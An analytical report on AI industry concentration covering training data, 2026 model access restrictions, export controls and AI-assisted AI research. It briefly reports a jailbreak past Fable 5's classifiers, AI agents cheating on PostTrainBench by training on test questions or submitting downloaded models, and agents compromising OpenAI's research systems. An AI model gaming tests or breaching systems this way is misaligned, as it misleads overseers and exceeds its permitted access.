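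Developers also train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a practice task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A coding task needs a copy of some software with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and tests that check the result automatically.

A model learns most from tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.01 when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. A task therefore becomes less useful once the model usually succeeds at it, so developers have to keep making or buying harder ones. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments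 over the following year.

Building practice tasks takes money and skill more than a large number of users. An outsider can build them from public software projects, using the code before a bug fix as the starting point, the bug report as the instruction, and the tests submitted with the fix as the checker. Operators of coding agents have an advantage in choosing tasks, because their records show where the current model fails in real work.

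### How strong is the loop from users to better models?

Companies that run AI products gather usage data that improves the next version, as Marciniak describes. A better version attracts more users, who produce more data. Marciniak does not measure the size of this effect, which determines whether a small lead grows into a dominant one.

Suppose that 10 per cent more users bring enough new data to improve the model slightly, and that the improvement attracts another 3 per cent. Those new users bring a further 0.9 per cent, and so on. If each round is a fraction g of the one before, the total is:

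total growth = initial growth ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.3, the initial 10 per cent grows to about 14.3 per cent and then levels off. Growth continues without limit only if g reaches 1. The companies best placed to measure g have little reason to publish it, so the public evidence is indirect.

An early experiment at OpenAI suggests that a small amount of user data can improve a model considerably. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models on customers' requests, together with sample answers and rankings from paid workers. Reviewers preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement-learning stage used only about 31,000 customer requests. WildChat, a later dataset, contains a million conversations collected by giving people access to ChatGPT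 through a public web page, so outsiders can also gather data on this scale.

Each additional record of the same kind should also be worth less than the one before. The error in estimating what users prefer is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so a company with 100 times as many conversations gets estimates only about ten times as precise. Coding agents may be different, because some failures are rare and appear only after hours of work. An operator with millions of sessions will see failures that a small competitor never does.

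Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is further evidence against a very strong loop. This evidence is weak because some makers of open-weight models have many users of their own, and they can also train on the outputs of stronger models, a practice called distillation. A loop may well exist, but these findings do not show that it is strong enough to shut out competitors by itself.

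### What openly licensed text can do

A newcomer could avoid licence fees and lawsuits by training only on text that anyone may freely use. To test this approach, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, software code and transcripts of more than a million videos. They accepted only text in the public domain or under licences that allow use for any purpose, and left out sources whose licence labels they did not trust.

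To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier open collections on every test. FineWeb, which contains unlicensed web text, gave the best results on most tests, but the Common Pile did better on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge. The Common Pile did much worse on everyday common sense, probably because it has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies or sport.

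The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Beat models of the same size and budget, including Llama 1, on more than half of the tests; strongest on knowledge and code |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Competitive with Llama 2 and others of the same size and budget |
| Qwen3 8B, trained by Alibaba | 36 trillion | Better than Comma on most tests |

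Openly licensed text was therefore enough to match models from 2023 with equal training budgets. Qwen3 8B had 18 to 36 times as many training tokens, so its lead does not show how much better unlicensed text is, but it does suggest that the quantity of open text is a problem. For the longer Comma run, the team repeated the data from the shorter one, using some sources up to 16 times. More repetition brings diminishing returns, so a run on tens of trillions of tokens would need far more open text or another source of data.

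### Making data and sharing it

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8.6 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens with about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half the compute of the Pluralis-8B run. A larger model would generate better text but use proportionally more compute. Developers also have to discard bad output. This is easier for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, than for history or law.

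Synthetic data thus reduces the need for other people's text but increases the need for compute, which is already concentrated. It also may not remove the legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic data from the Common Pile because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. Open web collections such as FineWeb are free to download but carry a similar risk, because the licence on the collection does not cover the copyright in each document.

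Organisations with private records can also pool them without handing them over. Garrido-Merchán describes data trusts, in which a trustee manages records on behalf of the people they concern, and data cooperatives, in which members own and run the pool. A third method, federated learning, leaves the records where they are:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains it on its own records and sends back the changed weights.
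3. The coordinator averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more records, and repeats the process.

With n records in total, of which participant k holds nₖ, the new weights are:

w = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

Hospitals or engineering firms could use this method to build a specialised model that no AI company could train from the web. Garrido-Merchán classifies such arrangements but does not test whether they can match a leading developer's data. Each participant needs enough compute to train the model, and the weights it sends back can reveal information about its records. The leading developers hold the largest collections of conversations and coding sessions, and they have little reason to join a pool.

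## Restricted models: Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Customers could not count on hosted access to the leading models in 2026. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public, and the US government then made it withdraw two later models from all users. OpenAI told a large customer that it would end the customer's access after a competitor bought the company.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These flaws let attackers crash machines, steal data or take control. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for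 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and wanted the makers of important software to fix their code first. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They received up to $100 million in free use, after which the price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

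In June Anthropic gave 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200, but declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations included power, water and health companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system.

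Mythos Preview's skill with vulnerabilities came from general ability in coding and reasoning, and Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tests. The partners were supposed to use it for defence, but the arrangement still gave some of the largest technology companies access to the strongest coding model of the time, which start-ups could not buy.

### The order of 12 June

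On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, would usually expose only something harmless.

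Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

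A billing address or internet connection can indicate where customers are, but not their nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' software rather than from people logged in to Claude. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool without opening an Anthropic account. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have needed every business using its models this way to check its own staff and users.

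### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

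Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed an argument with three steps:

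1. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
2. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are controlled technology.
3. Letting a foreigner use a model releases it to that person.

The third step is the weakest, because a user sends a prompt, gets text back and never sees the weights. In 2016 the export-control office wrote that merely potential access to a technology does not release it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could respond that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by analogy that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

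The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority more plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though this was a day before the letter became public. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop them. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

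### What each side said about the jailbreak

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and the administration issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

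Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases if the government applied the standard to everyone.

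If those tests are right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the comparison. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Sacks' claim is harder to assess because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the letter.

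### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and a set of American organisations regained access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. A government decision on a model already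 on sale went considerably further than an executive order from earlier that month, which had asked agencies to design a scheme for voluntary early access of up to 30 days.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government.

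OpenAI agreed, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the limits in early July, after government testing. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, but refusing would have carried an obvious risk, since it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

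Since October, Anthropic has run a single programme with three tiers of access for security work. Defense Access is for those who investigate incidents and analyse flaws, including small firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for a small group that may test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant to this tier together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

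Two customers can get very different abilities from the same model, depending on which access tier Anthropic has approved them for. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. With ordinary public access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed 4 attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access.

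### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model before then.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because two companies SpaceX now owns, Twitter and xAI, had broken them before. Elon Musk had admitted xAI's violations under oath. Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI did not give competition as a reason.

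Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*.

The cut-off never took effect, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline came. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. Even if the cut-off had gone ahead, programmers could have connected the tool to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement includes stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used, possibly to stop SpaceX from training Grok on OpenAI's answers, but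 the companies have published few details.

Cursor had 11 weeks' notice, a contract and a valuable owner to bargain for it, while Fable 5's users had no notice. European law would not have helped Cursor much. The EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider, not when the provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

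### Who can refuse whom

Access to a hosted model can fail at several points between the government and the person typing a prompt.

| Who can refuse | Whom they can refuse | How | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Laboratory, and through it any customer | Licence requirement, or a request before release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 |
| Cloud owner | Laboratory | Ending a rental of chips | None in these disputes |
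| Laboratory | Customer | Rejecting an application, or ending a contract | Glasswing; the notice to Cursor |
| Customer with its own product | That product's users | Choosing which models to offer | Grok Build |

The state has the widest reach, since one letter from it cut off every customer of two models within hours. It also helps choose individual users in the top tier of Anthropic's programme, and did so for a few weeks in the GPT-5.6 preview.

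Cloud owners did not refuse anyone in these disputes, but they still had influence. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, a supplier of its compute and a Glasswing partner, and its researchers' findings led to the order against Fable 5. SpaceX may have benefited from renting chips to Anthropic. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy that coding tool, but it kept supplying Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it. The consultancy IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic did not want to endanger its supply of compute, which is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. If IDC is right, renting out chips can protect a company's own products from being cut off, a protection unavailable to a start-up with nothing to offer in return.

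Customers can also refuse, by taking their business elsewhere. That threat is weakest when one laboratory is clearly ahead of its competitors, as Anthropic said it was in cybersecurity that spring.

### Did defenders get a useful head start?

The case for restriction is that attackers and defenders can use the same skill, so it matters who gets it first. If defenders find a flaw first, they can repair it before anyone exploits it. Glasswing's partners identified at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

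The benefit of the restriction depends on how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities the partners repaired, and the published totals do not include that number. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them. A list of unrepaired vulnerabilities is also dangerous if it leaks.

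The head start was also short. In late June, less than 12 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities while writing a third as many tokens. The public could use it from July, with safeguards. Open-weight models tend to reach similar ability within months, and their users can remove safeguards. Restricting a model can give developers a useful few months to fix flaws in software such as Linux or a web browser, but it cannot keep the ability from spreading for long unless other developers also hold back.

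Critics can answer that a defender outside the programme spends those months exposed. A water company that Anthropic has not selected faces the same attackers as one it has selected. The best reply is that much of the software is shared. When the maintainers of an operating system fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, whether or not they are in the programme. But these fixes do not protect software written for a single organisation. The October tiers partly address the complaint by letting smaller organisations apply, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within days.

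### Selection without due process

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, with independent assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company objected that it received a letter without specific reasons, was given only verbal evidence, and had no process it could follow.

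There were also reasons to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion somewhat, because it shows that the administration was worried about more than one company. But OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to shut down a product that was already in use.

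The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If a jailbreak really had made Fable 5 usable as a weapon, attackers could have exploited it during weeks of public consultation. That justifies acting first, but not omitting the reasons or the conditions for restoring access, which Commerce could have supplied within a few days. Just Security warns that without broader AI safety rules, the department may have no option except more private, one-off orders.

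The same objection applies to the laboratories. For six months Anthropic decided who could use the Mythos models without publishing a full list of members. Marciniak judges private power by whether people can see how a provider decides and whether they can appeal. The three tiers improve transparency, because applicants now know the criteria. As for appeals, Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work, but in October it still made the decisions itself, with the US government involved in the highest tier.

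### Countries that rent their AI

The June order made no exception for allies. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the consultancy TCS had just agreed to give 50,000 employees Claude. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Indian agencies and companies had recently received access to Mythos. When the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return, only American organisations got access. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners.

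The controls did limited damage. They lasted 18 days, American customers also lost the models, and Anthropic's other models kept working everywhere, apparently including the older Mythos Preview. A business with a substitute ready could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening.

Switching suppliers, however, gives less protection than it seems to. A foreign customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI in June would have found GPT-5.6 limited to partners that the same government had approved. A second American supplier protects against a dispute with one company, as in Cursor's case, but not against a decision by the US government. To protect itself against such a decision, a country needs a capable supplier under another government, or model weights it can run on its own chips.

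The US government has a reason for restraint. Rozenshtein thinks both sides wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign buyers have some influence as long as they can buy elsewhere, and more when the alternatives are nearly as good.

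## AI used to do AI research

A laboratory can use a model it hasn't released to help build the next one. If the model helps a lot and the laboratory doesn't share it, a small lead could become a large one within a few years, even over competitors with as many chips.

AI helps AI research mainly by raising algorithmic efficiency, meaning the results a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better training methods, cleaner data and faster code all raise it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI helps researchers find such improvements, which then produce more capable AI. Much of the debate is about whether this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Concentration can increase without that acceleration, because a lead widens whenever the leader gains more from AI than its followers do,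 even if progress is slowing for everyone.

### A small model of a growing lead

The numbers in this model are illustrative. If the leader's efficiency doubles a times a year and its followers' doubles b times, then after t years:

growth of the relative lead = 2^((a − b) × t)

When all developers use the same public model and it helps them equally, they improve at the same rate, so a developer that was ten times ahead stays ten times ahead. If the leader instead has a better private model and doubles its efficiency 1.5 times a year, while followers using public models double theirs 1.2 times, its relative lead grows by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87, in three years. The rate of 1.5 is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings.

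Diminishing returns would shrink this effect. If the private model's advantage halves every year because the easy improvements run out, the leader gains 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.075 extra doublings in the first three years. Its lead grows 1.44-fold over those years, and never more than 1.52-fold in total.

Leaks would also shrink the lead. If followers could copy what the leader knew four months earlier, by hiring its staff, reading papers or training on its models' answers, two developers that started level would drift apart for 20 months. The lead would then stay at four months of the leader's progress, or 1.41-fold. The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. But the lead can grow even if the delay stays constant. If AI helped the leader double its efficiency three times a year, a four-month delay would amount to a twofold lead.

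Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that laboratories with more compute can run more copies of the best AI on their own research. Two developers with access to the same model can therefore have very different values of a and b, so assuming that a public model helps everyone equally overstates how much it helps small developers.

### What AI agents achieve on research tasks

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which 18 models worked on their own to improve the training of a small language model. The models changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns prediction errors into adjustments to the weights. The starting code scored 3,290 and the human record is 2,600 (lower is better).

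| Model | Best score | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run | Share closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days | 19% |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 20.3% | 1.8 days | 13% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best closed model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best among models from companies known for releasing weights, and finished ahead of every OpenAI model in the comparison. Fable 5 ran for longer, but it was already well ahead after 24 hours, so the extra time does not explain its lead. The software around a model also affects its result. Kimi K3 closed 52.2 per cent of the gap when run with Prime Intellect's own agent program and 45.8 per cent when run with another. Each figure comes from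 a model's best run, and some runs were unfinished, so small differences in rank mean little.

PostTrainBench tests agents on a later stage of development, turning a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets ten hours on one H100 to improve a small open-weight model's score on a given exam. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists four models and seven exams, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health, for 28 model-exam pairs.

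When *PostTrainBench* (2026) appeared in March, small models tuned by the best AI agent averaged 23.2 per cent, against 51.1 per cent for the versions tuned by the models' own developers. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, reports that scores rose from 9.9 per cent in September 2025 to 41.8 per cent for Fable 5 in August 2026. The start-up Intology reached 44.7 per cent with Locus, an agent system that runs on Anthropic's Opus 5. Opus 5 without Locus scored 34.1 per cent. The benchmark's makers checked Intology's results for cheating.

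Intology's result is encouraging for outsiders, because a start-up built on a model it could buy and beat the strongest model on the list. But more compute also helped. On a variant of the test without the ten-hour limit, Locus reached 51.6 per cent using more than 4,000 hours of H100 time. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 per cent on the same variant and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 42.7 per cent, so the choice between those two models made little difference when a lot of compute was available.

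Agents have also done well in safety research. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team in Anthropic's fellows programme had agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to design a method. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. However, the agents could try many methods, while the researchers had to commit to one without testing and revising it.

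Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

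A program could score the results of all of these tasks. People chose the problem and decided what would count as success, and Anthropic reports that its models are still much weaker than skilled staff at choosing goals. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up the search for improvements on a defined problem, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which problems matter.

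### How much faster are the laboratories?

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing more than 80 per cent of it. The company warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic said the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

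*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. People still stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

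A large gain on one part of research can produce a small gain overall. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. If a project spent half its time on work that AI could speed up 52-fold and half on work it could not speed up at all, the project would go only about twice as fast:

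1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.96

Outside evidence suggests smaller gains than the companies' own polls. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved. These measures can differ because someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard may save days on a task that was hardly worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues report a survey result of 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

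Experiments would be better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. A METR trial found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers less productive. When METR tried to measure the effect again, many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The new sample therefore probably left out some of the people who benefit most from AI, so METR considered the data unreliable.

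METR examined Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers.

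This is the best evidence so far that the loop affects a leading laboratory's overall pace, because METR had internal data and measured progress in the models themselves. Separating AI's contribution from other causes is still difficult. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can therefore double the pace by finding a good new method.

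### The head start from private models

Leading laboratories use their models for research before the public can buy them. Anthropic's staff were already working with Mythos Preview when they answered the March poll. Anthropic released nothing comparable to the public until Fable 5 on 9 June, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI was running experiments on its Astra models by 20 July 2026 and still described Astra as forthcoming at the end of August. Both gaps are minimums, because neither company has published when its researchers first used the model.

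If the leader had its private advantage for only ten weeks a year, much less than the illustrative model assumed, its lead would grow 1.13-fold over three years instead of 1.87-fold. But a laboratory may already be using its next model by the time it releases the current one, in which case the advantage never lapses.

Some of the delay comes from safety work, and safety problems can also stop a laboratory from using its own model. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2 per cent and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI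 lost much of the use of its best model for a time but could move most of the chips to other work. A company with access to a model but no chips of its own could not do this.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

The main objection to the idea that AI can speed up its own development is that the ideas and code it produces still have to be tested on chips. Experiments already take most of a leading laboratory's research compute. If its chips are fully occupied, adding a thousand AI researchers may mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

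Whether this is right depends on whether research labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. With substitutes, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when careful thought lets a team skip experiments that would have failed. With complements, extra units of one soon become useless without more of the other, like drivers without lorries. Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Giving experiment compute C and research labour L equal weight, a standard formula is:

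research effort = (½ × C^((σ − 1) ÷ σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Labour and experiment compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the table, experiment compute stays at 1 while labour increases, as it would if a laboratory ran more AI researchers.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
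| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so laboratories should have used a lot more compute per researcher if the two are substitutes, and only slightly more if they are complements.

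Laboratories used far more compute per researcher, and the first specification estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. Models have grown so large that a near-full-scale experiment needs far more compute than it used to, and its price has risen faster than wages even though each calculation has become cheaper. By this measure, laboratories kept paying for experiments as they became more expensive, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The second specification gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

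The two specifications differ in what they assume researchers need. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments reliably predict what will happen at full scale, and the second is closer if a method has to be tested near full scale before anyone can trust it. Whitfill and Wu do not settle which is right, and could hardly have done so with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory could run, which is what the second specification is supposed to study, so it builds in part of that specification's close fit to the data.

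A developer without chips is at a disadvantage whether experiments and research labour are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, AI helps every developer less, and it helps those that can run few experiments the least. If they are substitutes, AI researchers can stand in for experiments, but they also run on chips, and a richer laboratory can afford more of them.

Publicly known improvements can also favour large developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that better methods made small training runs about 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier-scale runs 2.5 times as efficient. If those rates continued for three years, the gap between a large developer and a small one would widen 4.6-fold, even if every improvement were public. This effect is larger than that of the private model in the illustrative calculation. It would probably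 be smaller between a leading laboratory and a serious competitor, whose training runs are much closer in size.

### Could the loop speed itself up?

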